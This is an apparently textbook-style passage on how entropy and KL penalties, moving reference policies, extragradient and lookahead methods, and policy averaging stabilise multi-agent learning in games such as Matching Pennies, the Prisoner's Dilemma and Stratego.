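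$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\big[A(a)-\eta\ln\pi(a)-\eta H(\pi)\big]$$

where A(a) is the action's advantage, as before. Now compare action a with some fixed action b. Let z = ln[π(a)/π(b)], which is the log-odds if there are only two actions, and let D = Q(a) − Q(b) be the difference between their values. Dividing the equation by π(a), doing the same for b and subtracting removes the entropy term, which is common to both:

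$$\frac{dz}{dt}=D(z)-\eta z$$

D depends on the policies of all the agents, so from here on z stands for the whole list of log-ratios, one for each agent, state and action other than b. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) uses an equivalent equation for smooth Q-learning, in which an agent's action probabilities rise exponentially with its value estimates. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation for Markov games.

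The new term pulls every log-ratio back towards zero, where the agent plays all its actions equally often, and it pulls harder the further the policy has moved. Value differences cannot exceed some bound B, so once a log-ratio is larger than B/η, this pull is stronger than any push from the value differences. The agents can therefore no longer drift to the edge of the policy space, where some action has probability zero. However, the resulting limit on the log-ratios is loose. In Matching Pennies with η = 0.1, it only guarantees each action a probability of about two in a billion.

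The same term also makes the agents forget. Solving the equation for a single log-ratio gives

$$z(t)=e^{-\eta t}z(0)+\int_0^t e^{-\eta(t-u)}D(u)\,du$$

Without the penalty, z is a running total in which a payoff difference from the first minute of training counts as much as the latest one. With the penalty, a payoff difference that is 1/η time units old has only 37% of its original weight. Cycling in Matching Pennies depends on old payoffs. When Column switches sides, Row keeps playing the wrong action until new losses have cancelled its accumulated gains. The penalty shrinks those gains, so Row switches sooner.

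Near an equilibrium, what matters is the Jacobian. If J is the Jacobian of D, then the Jacobian of the damped equation is J − ηI, and subtracting a multiple of the identity matrix lowers every eigenvalue by η. The rotation speeds stay the same. An equilibrium z* of the damped equation is therefore stable, with deviations that shrink exponentially, exactly when

$$\max_k \operatorname{Re}\mu_k(J^*)<\eta$$

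where $\mu_k(J^*)$ are the eigenvalues of J at z*. The penalty usually moves the equilibrium, so J has to be evaluated at the new position.

In games with several states, the agents' values in the equations of Geng and colleagues include future rewards but not future entropy bonuses. Other algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, treat the bonus as ordinary reward, so an agent may also prefer an action because it leads to states where acting randomly loses little reward. This changes D and hence J, but the −ηz term remains.

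### Matching Pennies with a penalty

Near the equilibrium, the equations for Matching Pennies are now

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt}=z_2-\eta z_1,\qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt}=-z_1-\eta z_2$$

The penalty changes the eigenvalues from ±i to −η ± i. One lap still takes 2π units of learning time, but each lap now multiplies the deviation by $e^{-2\pi\eta}$. At η = 0.1, about 53% of the deviation is left after one lap and 4% after five.

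Discrete steps still push outward, so the damping has to outweigh them. The earlier step-size condition with a = −η and b = 1 gives

$$\alpha<\frac{2\eta}{1+\eta^2}$$

which is about 0.198 at η = 0.1. With α = 0.1, the deviation halves about every 139 steps, whereas without the penalty it doubled in the same number of steps. With α = 0.3, it grows by about 1.5% per step despite the penalty.

Convergence is slow when the penalty is weak. At the best step size, which is half the limit, halving the deviation takes roughly 1.4/η² steps, where η is the penalty strength. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of steps from about 139 to about 13,900.

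Shrinking step sizes now also work. With $\alpha_h=1/h$, the undamped agents kept circling at a fixed distance, but with the penalty that distance falls roughly as $h^{-\eta}$. This is slow at $\eta = 0.1$, where a million steps reduce the distance only to about a quarter of its initial value.

So far this concerns small deviations. For one-shot zero-sum games with two agents, the quantity G from the earlier recurrence proof extends the result to every starting point with fully mixed policies. With an entropy regulariser, G equals the total KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policies, plus a constant. Here KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/ρ(a)]. Measured from the equilibrium of the penalised game, that divergence changes at the rate

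$$-\eta\sum_i\big[\mathrm{KL}(x_i^*\|x_i)+\mathrm{KL}(x_i\|x_i^*)\big]$$

The agents' ordinary payoffs cancel as before, leaving only the penalty, so the divergence falls at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t}$ for any η above zero. The penalty makes each agent's payoff curve downwards as a function of its own policy, which turns a zero-sum game into a strictly monotone one. Hussain and colleagues prove convergence in this way for a wider class of games that includes networks of zero-sum games.

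### Games that need a stronger penalty

Any positive η stops the cycling in Matching Pennies because the eigenvalues at the equilibrium have real parts of zero. In Shapley's game with payoffs of 0 and 1, the largest real part at the equilibrium is 1/6. The equilibrium is symmetric, so the penalty doesn't move it, and η must be above about 0.17 to make it stable. At η = 0.1, the equilibrium still repels nearby paths.

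In this game, the agents earn more in the cycle than at the equilibrium, so a penalty strong enough to stop the cycle reduces their reward by a third. Hussain and colleagues give a condition under which learning that never settles outperforms the equilibrium, and show examples in which rewards fall as more exploration pushes the agents towards the equilibrium.

The penalty also has less effect when the environment has its own slow dynamics. In the resource model of the last section, the coordinates were the share of cooperators and the resource level. An entropy bonus damps only the share of cooperators, so the real part of the eigenvalues falls by η/2 instead of η. In the example with eigenvalues of 0.15 ± 0.48i, η would have to exceed about 0.31 to make the real part negative.

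Without a penalty, a cloud of starting points in Matching Pennies keeps its area in log-odds coordinates. With one, the area shrinks at rate 2η, as it does in every one-shot game with two agents and two actions each. Learning can't follow a closed loop in these games, because the region inside the loop would have to keep its area. With more agents, actions or states, shrinking volume is weaker evidence of convergence, because a cloud can keep stretching while it becomes very thin, as happens in many chaotic systems. Geng and colleagues show that the penalty lowers the growth rate of the volume by η for every coordinate, but that alone doesn't prove convergence.

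### Penalties that look alike

Deep reinforcement learning uses several penalties similar to this one, but not all of them damp the cycling. A KL penalty keeps a policy π close to a reference policy ρ. If ρ is uniform over M actions, then KL(π‖ρ) = ln M − H(π), so penalising it is the same as adding an entropy bonus. If ρ is any other fixed policy, the penalty pulls π towards ρ instead of towards the uniform policy. Many training methods instead penalise the distance from the agent's own previous policy, to prevent abrupt changes.

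Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put both kinds of KL penalty into a single update, which they call magnetic mirror descent:

$$\pi_{h+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)Q_h(a)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_h)\Big\}$$

With two actions, the solution in log-odds is

$$z_{h+1}=\frac{z_h+\alpha D_h+\alpha\eta z_\rho}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

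where $z_\rho$ is the log-odds of the reference policy. If η = 0, this reduces to $z_{h+1}=z_h+\alpha D_h$. That is multiplicative weights, the rule that spirals outward in Matching Pennies. So the unstable rule already contains a KL penalty towards the previous policy, and strengthening that penalty is just another way of reducing the step size.

| Penalty | What it does to the log-odds | Effect on cycling in Matching Pennies |
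|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus in the payoff | Pulls them towards zero | Damps it |
| KL penalty towards a fixed reference | Pulls them towards the reference | Damps it, but around a shifted equilibrium |
| KL penalty towards the previous policy | Shortens each step | Slows the outward spiral without stopping it |

A fixed reference can shift the opponent's policy more than the policy it penalises. Suppose that η = 0.1 in Matching Pennies, that Row's reference plays the first action with probability 0.9, and that Column's reference is an even split. Row ends up playing its first action with probability 0.505, almost the same as without the reference. Column moves further from an even split, playing its first action with probability of about 0.446. This happens because the penalty pulls Row towards its first action, so Row can only be at rest if Column's policy makes that action slightly worse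 than the other.

The penalty towards the previous policy does have a purpose. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an update with an entropy bonus of strength η and a KL penalty of strength κ towards the previous policy, so κ corresponds to 1/α above. For Matching Pennies, their condition for convergence near the equilibrium is

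$$\eta(\eta+2\kappa)>1$$

With η = 0.5 and κ = 1, the left side is 1.25, and the policies converged in their experiment. With η = 0.3 and κ = 1, it is 0.69, and the policies went into a limit cycle. If η is 0.1, κ must be above 4.95. If η is zero, no κ is large enough. The KL penalty therefore makes the steps small enough for the policies to converge with a weak entropy bonus, but it cannot replace the bonus. Ota and colleagues introduce the KL penalty as the remedy for non-stationarity and the entropy bonus as a remedy for overfitting to one's own policy, but their theorem doesn't support separating the two roles this way.

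Their condition is local, meaning that it guarantees convergence only from policies close to the equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues prove convergence from any fully mixed starting point if the step size α is at most η/L², where L measures how strongly payoffs respond to changes in policy. In Matching Pennies L is 1, so at η = 0.1 the theorem covers step sizes up to 0.1, about half of what the local condition allows.

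The penalty's effect also depends on where the algorithm applies it. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) contrasts magnetic mirror descent, which penalises the policy update, with regularised Nash dynamics, which subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. In a game with one decision, both pull the policy in the same way. In a longer game, a penalty in the reward also enters the value function, so it influences earlier decisions that lead to the penalised state.

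Some reference policies change during training. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, describes one of its baselines as a penalty that pulls the agent towards a moving average of its own network weights. If the average moves slowly, it acts much like a fixed reference for the length of a cycle, but if it follows the policy closely, the penalty does little more than pull the agent towards its previous policy, and most of the damping is lost.

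### Does the distinction matter for neural networks?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common deep reinforcement learning methods, limits how much each update can change the policy. It also has an optional entropy bonus, which popular software libraries set to zero or nearly zero. If the analysis above also holds for neural networks, PPO with these settings should do badly in games that reward mixed policies, and a larger bonus should help.

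Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues ran the largest test in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). They trained seven algorithms on five two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, such as a version of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. In about 7,000 runs, they measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent would win on average against the trained policy. PPO and two related methods matched or beat the four more specialised algorithms. Averaged over the games, these three methods did best with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular libraries ranged from 0 to 0.01.

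We would expect this result from damping. In Matching Pennies, the number of steps differs a hundredfold between settings of 0.1 and 0.01. But the experiment does not isolate damping, because a larger bonus also makes the agents try more actions, which can help even when nothing cycles. The sample of games is also narrow, since four of the five are variants of noughts and crosses or the board game Hex. Another limitation is that all runs stopped at 10 million steps.

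An ablation by Ota and colleagues is harder to interpret, although it looks like more direct evidence. They trained agents on five board games and then removed one penalty at a time. Without the entropy bonus, performance dropped in all five games. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined, while the policy's entropy fell almost to zero. Without the KL penalty, the policy changed more abruptly and performance also dropped, notably in 9×9 Go.

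These board games have no hidden information, and the players take turns. Once the values of later positions are settled, each position is a single-agent problem, with no opponent choosing at the same time to cause cycling. Ota and colleagues use this to prove, working back from the final positions, that their method converges in any such game of finite length. The decline in Animal Shogi may therefore have come from lost exploration, and it is weak evidence about whether entropy stops cycles.

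### The equilibrium that the agents reach

Setting dz/dt to zero in the damped equation gives z = D/η. In terms of probabilities, every agent's policy in every state then satisfies

$$\pi_i(a)=\frac{\exp(Q_i(a)/\eta)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q_i(a')/\eta)}$$

where the values $Q_i$ depend on the other agents' policies, which satisfy the same formula. This is the logit form of a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe people who usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. In the general definition, as *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives it, each action has positive probability, better actions have higher probability than worse ones, and the probabilities vary continuously with the payoffs.

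In one-shot games, the logit form is also a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every agent's payoff includes the entropy bonus. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) notes that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. For a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that the current policies converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game when the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule.

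In Matching Pennies, the softened equilibrium is still an even split, but only because the penalty happens to pull towards the policy that the agents should play anyway. Garrido-Merchán uses a zero-sum game in which Row earns 2 if both agents play their first action, 1 if both play their second, and −1 otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium, both play their first action with probability 0.4. The logit formula instead gives 0.409 for Row and 0.393 for Column at η = 0.1, and 0.489 and 0.391 at η = 1. The agents settle, but on slightly wrong policies. Correcting this bias requires an additional mechanism, such as a reference policy that the algorithm resets from time to time.

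Garrido-Merchán gives another explanation of why entropy stabilises learning. A best response is discontinuous. In Matching Pennies, Row's best response jumps from one pure action to the other as Column's probability passes one half. The logit formula replaces the jump with a smooth curve. If the penalty is strong enough, the map from the agents' current policies to their smoothed responses is a contraction, so it has a single fixed point and repeated responses converge to it, as in the proof for a single Q-learner.

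This explanation is correct but applies only when the penalty is strong. In Matching Pennies, the smoothed response has slope 1/η at the equilibrium, so the map is a contraction only if η is above 1. This is Ota and colleagues' condition with κ = 0, where agents jump straight to their smoothed responses. A penalty of 0.1 is far too weak to meet it, but even at low η, damping from the penalty stabilises learning if agents take small steps.

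General guarantees of convergence tend to need strong penalties. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, show that agents learning independently with exact values converge at a linear rate if the penalty is large enough. They acknowledge that a penalty this large prevents the result from approximating a Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues prove convergence in every one-shot game once η exceeds a bound that grows with the number of agents. For Matching Pennies, that bound is 2, although any positive η suffices in continuous time.

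### Removing chaos in a game with states

The two-state version of Matching Pennies, in which Row's actions switch the state and learning turns chaotic at high discount factors, is a harder test. Playing every action half the time remains an equilibrium at any η. Without the penalty, the eigenvalues at this equilibrium are ±i/2 at every discount factor. The penalty changes them to −η ± i/2, so the equilibrium is locally stable for any positive η.

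But local stability guarantees nothing further from the equilibrium, where the chaos occurred. The evidence for stability there comes from Geng and colleagues, who found negative Lyapunov exponents at η = 0.1 for every discount factor they tested. In simulations from ten random starting points, the agents converged to the even split.

A path that ends at this equilibrium should have an exponent of −η (−0.1 in these units) for any discount factor. The proof of stability covers only paths that start near the equilibrium. The evidence that all paths end there is numerical and comes from a single game with four policy parameters.

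### When the penalty creates or destroys cooperation

In zero-sum games, the main question is whether agents reach the equilibrium. Other games may have several equilibria, and the penalty can change which ones exist. Geng and colleagues study this in the Prisoner's Dilemma introduced earlier, where both agents move to a bad state without rewards if either defects. In the good state, an agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 5. The discount factor is 0.9.

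Without a penalty, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. If both agents always cooperate, each can expect a discounted total of 40, which a single defection would cut to about 16. If both always defect, an agent that cooperates alone loses 1 and gains nothing in return, because the environment collapses anyway.

Geng and colleagues compare four strengths of the penalty. Solving the equilibrium condition for two agents with the same policy gives the following stable outcomes, with rewards that exclude the entropy bonus:

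| η | Probability of cooperating in the good state | Discounted reward from the good state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 or nearly 1 | 0.7 or 40 |
| 1.5 | Nearly 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.52 or nearly 1 | 3.7 or 40 |
| 5.5 | 0.51 | 3.6 |

At η = 0.5, the penalty makes defectors cooperate occasionally, but too rarely for cooperating to earn more reward than defecting. At η = 1.5, the low-cooperation outcome disappears. The penalty pushes defectors towards an even split between cooperating and defecting, and before they reach it, cooperating starts to earn more. The rewards then raise the probability of cooperation almost to 1.

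At η = 3, full cooperation is still stable, but agents can also get stuck near an even split, because the penalty outweighs the modest advantage that cooperation has there. At η = 5.5, full cooperation is no longer stable. The agents choose almost at random, at least one of them defects in about three out of four rounds in the good state, and they lose more than 90% of the reward they could have had. Learning is still stable, so a plot of the settled policies would not reveal the problem.

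According to the same equation, cooperation is the only stable outcome when η is between about 0.9 and 2.0, and it disappears when η is above about 4.7. These limits depend on the rewards because η is measured in the same units. If all rewards doubled, η would have to double to have the same effect.

The penalty's success at η = 1.5 also depends on a narrow margin. With these rewards, agents do better by cooperating once both cooperate with a probability of at least 0.48, and the penalty pulls that probability towards 0.5, just above the threshold. If the benefit of cooperation were 4.5 instead of 5, the threshold would be slightly above 0.5. The penalty would then keep defecting agents just below it, and no value of η would make cooperation the only stable outcome.

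## Can agents reach the original equilibrium and not a softened one?

As the last section showed, an entropy bonus usually moves the equilibrium. To weigh this bias against the speed of learning, change the payoffs in Matching Pennies so that Row receives 3 if both agents play heads, 1 if both play tails and −1 if they differ. Column still receives the negative. At the Nash equilibrium, both play heads with probability 1/3. With the bonus, Row's probability of heads p and Column's probability q instead satisfy

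$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{6q-2}{\eta},\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{2-6p}{\eta}$$

The table below gives the solutions. The duality gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to a best response while the other kept its strategy, so it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. The last column gives the number of learning steps needed to halve a small deviation from the softened equilibrium at the best step size.

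| η | Row's p | Column's q | Duality gap | Steps to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.31 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.046 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 0.3345 | 0.3322 | 0.0046 | 25,000 |

At η = 1, Row loses the most from softening. Its equilibrium policy guarantees an average of 0.33 per round, but its softened policy guarantees only 0.07. For small η, the bias is proportional to η, while the number of steps needed grows like 1/η². Cutting the bias by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as many steps.

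### Lowering the penalty during training

The most direct remedy is to start with a large η and lower it gradually, so that the softened equilibrium moves towards the original one and the agents follow. But η must not fall too fast. The largest stable step size shrinks along with η, so each step removes only a share of the deviation proportional to η². If these shares add up to a finite total, the agents never reach the original equilibrium. When η falls like $h^{-a}$, the total is infinite only for a ≤ 1/2. In ordinary Matching Pennies, where the penalty doesn't shift the equilibrium, the faster schedule $\eta_h=1/h$ permanently leaves about 52% of a small initial deviation, even with the best step size at every update.

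The alternative is to pick one small η and keep it. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, cite methods that bring the duality gap down to ε in about ln(1/ε)/ε steps by setting η in proportion to ε. These methods avoid the 1/η² factor in the number of steps by combining the penalty with extrapolation. However, the user must choose η based on the planned length of training, and the guarantee covers only the final step. Cai and colleagues point out that any averaging method could trivially meet such a guarantee by switching to the average policy at the end. For a penalty that falls continually, they cite a guarantee that holds at every step, but it only bounds the gap after T steps at order $T^{-1/4}$.

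Annealing works better in practice than the theory guarantees. Sokota and colleagues proved convergence only for a fixed penalty, but they also tested magnetic mirror descent while lowering both η and the step size. They used four small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker. The current policies approached a Nash equilibrium about as fast as counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker whose guarantee covers only the average policy. An improved version of counterfactual regret minimisation did best.

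The largest test so far is Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos by self-play. One network arranges the pieces and is trained with an entropy bonus. A second network moves them and is trained with a KL penalty towards a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. The strength of both terms falls during training, each according to its own power law, and so does the second network's learning rate.

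Sokota and colleagues adjusted the size of the updates along with the strength of the penalty, as the damping condition requires. They report that lowering the penalty too cautiously left the policy weak. Lowering it too aggressively brought quick gains, but then the policy's entropy collapsed, and the policy learned little more and was often easy for opponents to exploit. Ablations with three runs each confirmed that both schedules mattered, although they did not retune the remaining settings after removing a schedule.

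Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from game to game, while Ataraxos kept the same strategy, so the result is some evidence that the strategy is hard to exploit. But nobody has measured how far the strategy is from equilibrium. The result also isn't due to the training method alone, because Ataraxos searched ahead before each move.

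The search itself depends on regularisation. It makes one more magnetic mirror descent update for the current position, with KL penalties for moving away from the trained policy and from the random one. The trained policy's Elo rating (higher is stronger) was 2095 without search and 2218 with it. Removing the penalty for moving away from the trained policy lowered the rating with search to 1733, because the search overfitted to quirks of the network that other opponents don't share.

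### Moving the reference policy

One can also keep η fixed and move the policy towards which the penalty pulls. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, give the procedure:

1. Choose a reference policy $\rho_i$ for each agent, such as the uniform policy.
2. Subtract $\eta\ln[\pi_i(a)/\rho_i(a)]$ from each agent's reward and add the opponent's corresponding term, so that the game stays zero-sum.
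3. Let the agents learn until their policies settle.
4. Make those policies the new references and repeat.

The penalty makes the agents settle within each round, as in the last section. Moving the reference between rounds then removes the penalty's bias. The penalty exerts no pull on an agent that plays its own reference, so if a round ends with the same policies it began with, those policies are an equilibrium of the original game.

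In log-odds, with D the value difference between the two actions, a full round amounts to

$$z_k=z_{k-1}+\frac{1}{\eta}D(z_k)$$

This looks like a step of multiplicative weights with step size 1/η, except that D depends on the new policies instead of the old ones. That difference makes the policies spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it. If the learning dynamics rotate at speed b, a round with a moving reference divides the deviation from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+b^2/\eta^2}$, the same factor by which the ordinary step would multiply it.

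In the lopsided game, b is 4/3, so each round at η = 1 shrinks a small deviation to about 60% of its size. Starting from uniform references, Row's and Column's probabilities of heads are (0.466, 0.311) after one round, (0.369, 0.267) after two and (0.313, 0.291) after three. The duality gap falls from 0.31 after the first round to 0.10 after the fifth and below 0.01 after the tenth. A strong penalty is no longer a problem, because it makes each round short and the bias still disappears over successive rounds.

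The proof measures the distance from the Nash equilibrium π* to the policies $\pi_k$ at the end of round k. Summed over the agents,

$$\sum_i\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\|\pi_{k,i})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\|\pi_{k-1,i})\big]\le-\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k,i}\|\pi_{k-1,i})$$

The distance to equilibrium therefore falls in every round by at least as much as the policies moved, and it stops falling only when the policies stop moving. The result extends to games with many moves and hidden information, but it assumes the agents solve each round exactly.

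DeepNash, an earlier Stratego system, applied this idea with neural networks under the name regularised Nash dynamics. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it on ordinary Matching Pennies, with η = 0.2 and references that play heads with probability 0.999. After the first round, Row plays heads with probability 0.896 and Column with probability 0.263. These are still far from an even split, so a bad reference takes several rounds to overcome. DeepNash ran a fixed number of learning steps per round instead of solving each round exactly, and blended each reference gradually into the next. Its network gave every action some probability, including blunders, so the researchers also had to remove very small probabilities.

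DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and ranked third there, though according to Sokota and colleagues the strongest players had largely left the site by then. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, and Niemeijer was among those who beat it. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos, which also needed about a thirtieth as many games. The two systems differ in their networks, simulators and use of search, so this comparison does not show whether annealing works better than a moving reference. They never played each other, because the DeepNash code no longer runs.

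In their 2022 experiments with magnetic mirror descent, Sokota and colleagues also tried keeping η fixed while the reference trailed behind the current policy. This variant, too, appeared to converge to a Nash equilibrium and was competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation. In Leduc poker, one of the four games tested, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the method of Perolat and colleagues had taken 200,000.

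### Looking ahead instead of adding a penalty

The spiral in Matching Pennies arises because each agent responds to payoffs that are about to change. Extragradient methods address this directly. The agents work out where an ordinary step would take them, evaluate the payoffs there, and then take the real step from their original position:

$$\hat{x}=x_h+\alpha F(x_h),\qquad x_{h+1}=x_h+\alpha F(\hat{x})$$

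If the dynamics rotate at speed b, each complete step multiplies the squared deviation by $1-\alpha^2b^2+\alpha^4b^4$, so the deviation shrinks whenever αb is below 1. In ordinary Matching Pennies with α = 0.7, a small deviation halves about every five steps. With an entropy bonus of 0.1, halving took at least 139 steps. The optimistic methods described earlier avoid the second evaluation by extrapolating from the previous payoffs. Neither they nor the two-evaluation method shifts the equilibrium.

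The guarantees for whole games are weaker than this local calculation suggests. For two-player zero-sum games, Cai and colleagues cite proofs that the duality gap under the extragradient and optimistic gradient methods shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and that these methods can do no better in the worst case. Adding a gradually fading pull towards the starting point improves the rate to $1/T$. Optimistic multiplicative weights converges faster in some games and arbitrarily slowly in others, so no rate holds for all games of a given size.

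*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a large step for the prediction and a small one for the update. When the prediction step is very large, each agent in effect responds to an opponent that has already switched to its best response. If the equilibrium is unique, the duality gap eventually falls by a constant factor per step. That factor depends on the game and may be very close to 1, so convergence can still be slow. In experiments, the method matched and sometimes beat the optimistic gradient method. The paper also gives $1/\sqrt{t}$ as the best known rate for all zero-sum games, but the $1/T$ results are faster.

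Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024), in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bring this approach to neural networks. They combine all the agents' gradients into a single vector field F and look for a point x* from which no allowed move goes along F:

$$\langle F(x^*),x-x^*\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for every allowed }x$$

This is called a variational inequality. In their setting, x contains the weights of both the value networks and the policies, because even a single agent's policy and value estimates keep changing in response to each other during training.

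Their main method, lookahead, saves a copy $x_{\text{old}}$ of all the weights, makes k ordinary updates and then moves part of the way back:

$$x\leftarrow x_{\text{old}}+c\,(x-x_{\text{old}}),\qquad 0\le c\le1$$

Moving back takes the agents across the loop they trace around the equilibrium. In Matching Pennies with a step size of 0.1 and c = 1/2, a lap of this loop lasts about 63 steps. With k = 10, each round of lookahead leaves 90% of the deviation from equilibrium. With k = 31, the agents average two nearly opposite points, and only 9% remains. With k = 63, they return to the same side of the loop before averaging, and the deviation grows by 18%. So k has to suit the length of a lap, which is rarely known in a large simulation. Sidahmed and Chavdarova nest several values of k, so the method depends less on any one of them.

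Sidahmed and Chavdarova added lookahead and extragradient updates to a standard algorithm in which each agent's value network takes every agent's observations and actions as input during training. In Rock-Paper-Scissors and Matching Pennies, the policies came closer to equilibrium than with ordinary optimisers. Coordination also improved in Predator-prey, a simulated pursuit game. That result is weaker evidence about rotation, because there is no known equilibrium to compare with. Sidahmed and Chavdarova also caution against judging such agents by their rewards.

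Another approach changes the learning rule itself. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, revive the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics from evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=[A(a)]_+-\pi(a)\sum_{a'}[A(a')]_+$$

Here A(a) is the action's advantage, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The growth of an action's probability under this equation does not depend on how common the action already is, whereas under the earlier learning equation a rare action's probability grows slowly even when the action is much better than the others.

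In zero-sum games, the sum of the squared positive advantages falls until the agents reach an equilibrium. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, the linear part of the equation is a pure rotation, so the damping comes only from smaller terms. These weaken as the agents approach, and the deviation shrinks like 1/t rather than exponentially. With a fixed step size, overshooting eventually outweighs the damping. At α = 0.1, the agents end up on a loop where their probabilities swing about 0.03 either side of one half.

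Zhang and Stella therefore use shrinking steps, and prove that the expected sum of squared positive advantages falls at a rate of $t^{-2/3}$. If the observed payoffs are noisy, it stops falling at a level proportional to the noise. This is because $[\cdot]_+$ discards negative errors and keeps positive ones, so noise makes actions look better than they are. The method avoids the bias of a penalty, but noise introduces another bias that more training alone does not remove.

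The BNN dynamics have the greatest advantage when the game changes during training. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with drifting payoffs, they stayed near the moving equilibrium, while learning with a periodically updated reference policy oscillated widely. A reference policy that suited the old payoffs pulls the agents in the wrong direction after a change, and the user has to tune the strength of the pull and the timing of the updates.

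### Playing the average

Average policies converge in zero-sum games even when the current ones cycle. Cai and colleagues exploit this by making the agents actually play the average. Each agent i runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background, which produces policies $x_i^1, x_i^2, \dots$, but in round t it plays the mean $\bar{x}_i^t$ of the first t of them. The background algorithm needs to know the payoffs against the opponent's latest background policy, which the opponent never plays. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, the agent can recover them from two successive observations:

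$$v_i(x^t)=t\,v_i(\bar{x}^t)-(t-1)\,v_i(\bar{x}^{t-1})$$

When optimistic multiplicative weights runs in the background, the duality gap after T rounds is of order ln(d)/T, where d is the largest number of actions available to any agent. Earlier methods with a 1/T rate depended much more strongly on d. The guarantee holds at every round and requires neither a penalty nor advance knowledge of T.

The formula also multiplies any error in the observed payoffs by t, so exact payoffs matter more as training continues. The method also relies on averaging policies, which is hard to do with neural networks.

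Still, a moving average of the network's weights that favours recent values is a rough substitute that works well in practice. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a two-player strategy game with hidden information, using PPO with an entropy bonus. The averaged weights consistently played better than the latest ones, and the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues found that such an average performed as well as the latest weights or better, and varied less between runs. These averages cover recent networks, which are presumably similar enough for averaging their weights to make sense. The improvement may come from smoothing out noisy updates and need not mean that the policies were cycling.

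### When agents see only their own rewards

Most of the rates above assume that each agent learns what every one of its actions would have earned. In many simulations, an agent sees only the reward for the action it took (bandit feedback). *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that the current policies then cannot converge as fast as their average. If the agents cannot see each other's actions, the root-mean-square duality gap of the current policies can shrink no faster than $T^{-1/4}$ in the worst case, while an average policy can achieve $T^{-1/2}$.

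Their proof uses a game in which Row's probability of losing a round is as follows, with ε a small unknown number:

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row plays second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Column's equilibrium policy is an even split for every ε, but Row's depends on ε. If Column plays an even split, both of Row's actions lose half the time, so Row learns nothing about ε. If Column's policy is δ away from an even split, ε changes Row's chance of losing by only 2δε, and Row needs roughly $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds to detect the change.

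If Column can experiment freely, δ can be as large as 1/2, and Row can detect an ε of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T rounds. If Column's own policy has to converge, δ must shrink too, so the agents give each other less variation to learn from as they converge. When δ and ε are the same size, Row needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, which gives the rate $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, the average policy takes ten thousand rounds to reach a gap of 0.01, and the current policy takes a hundred million.

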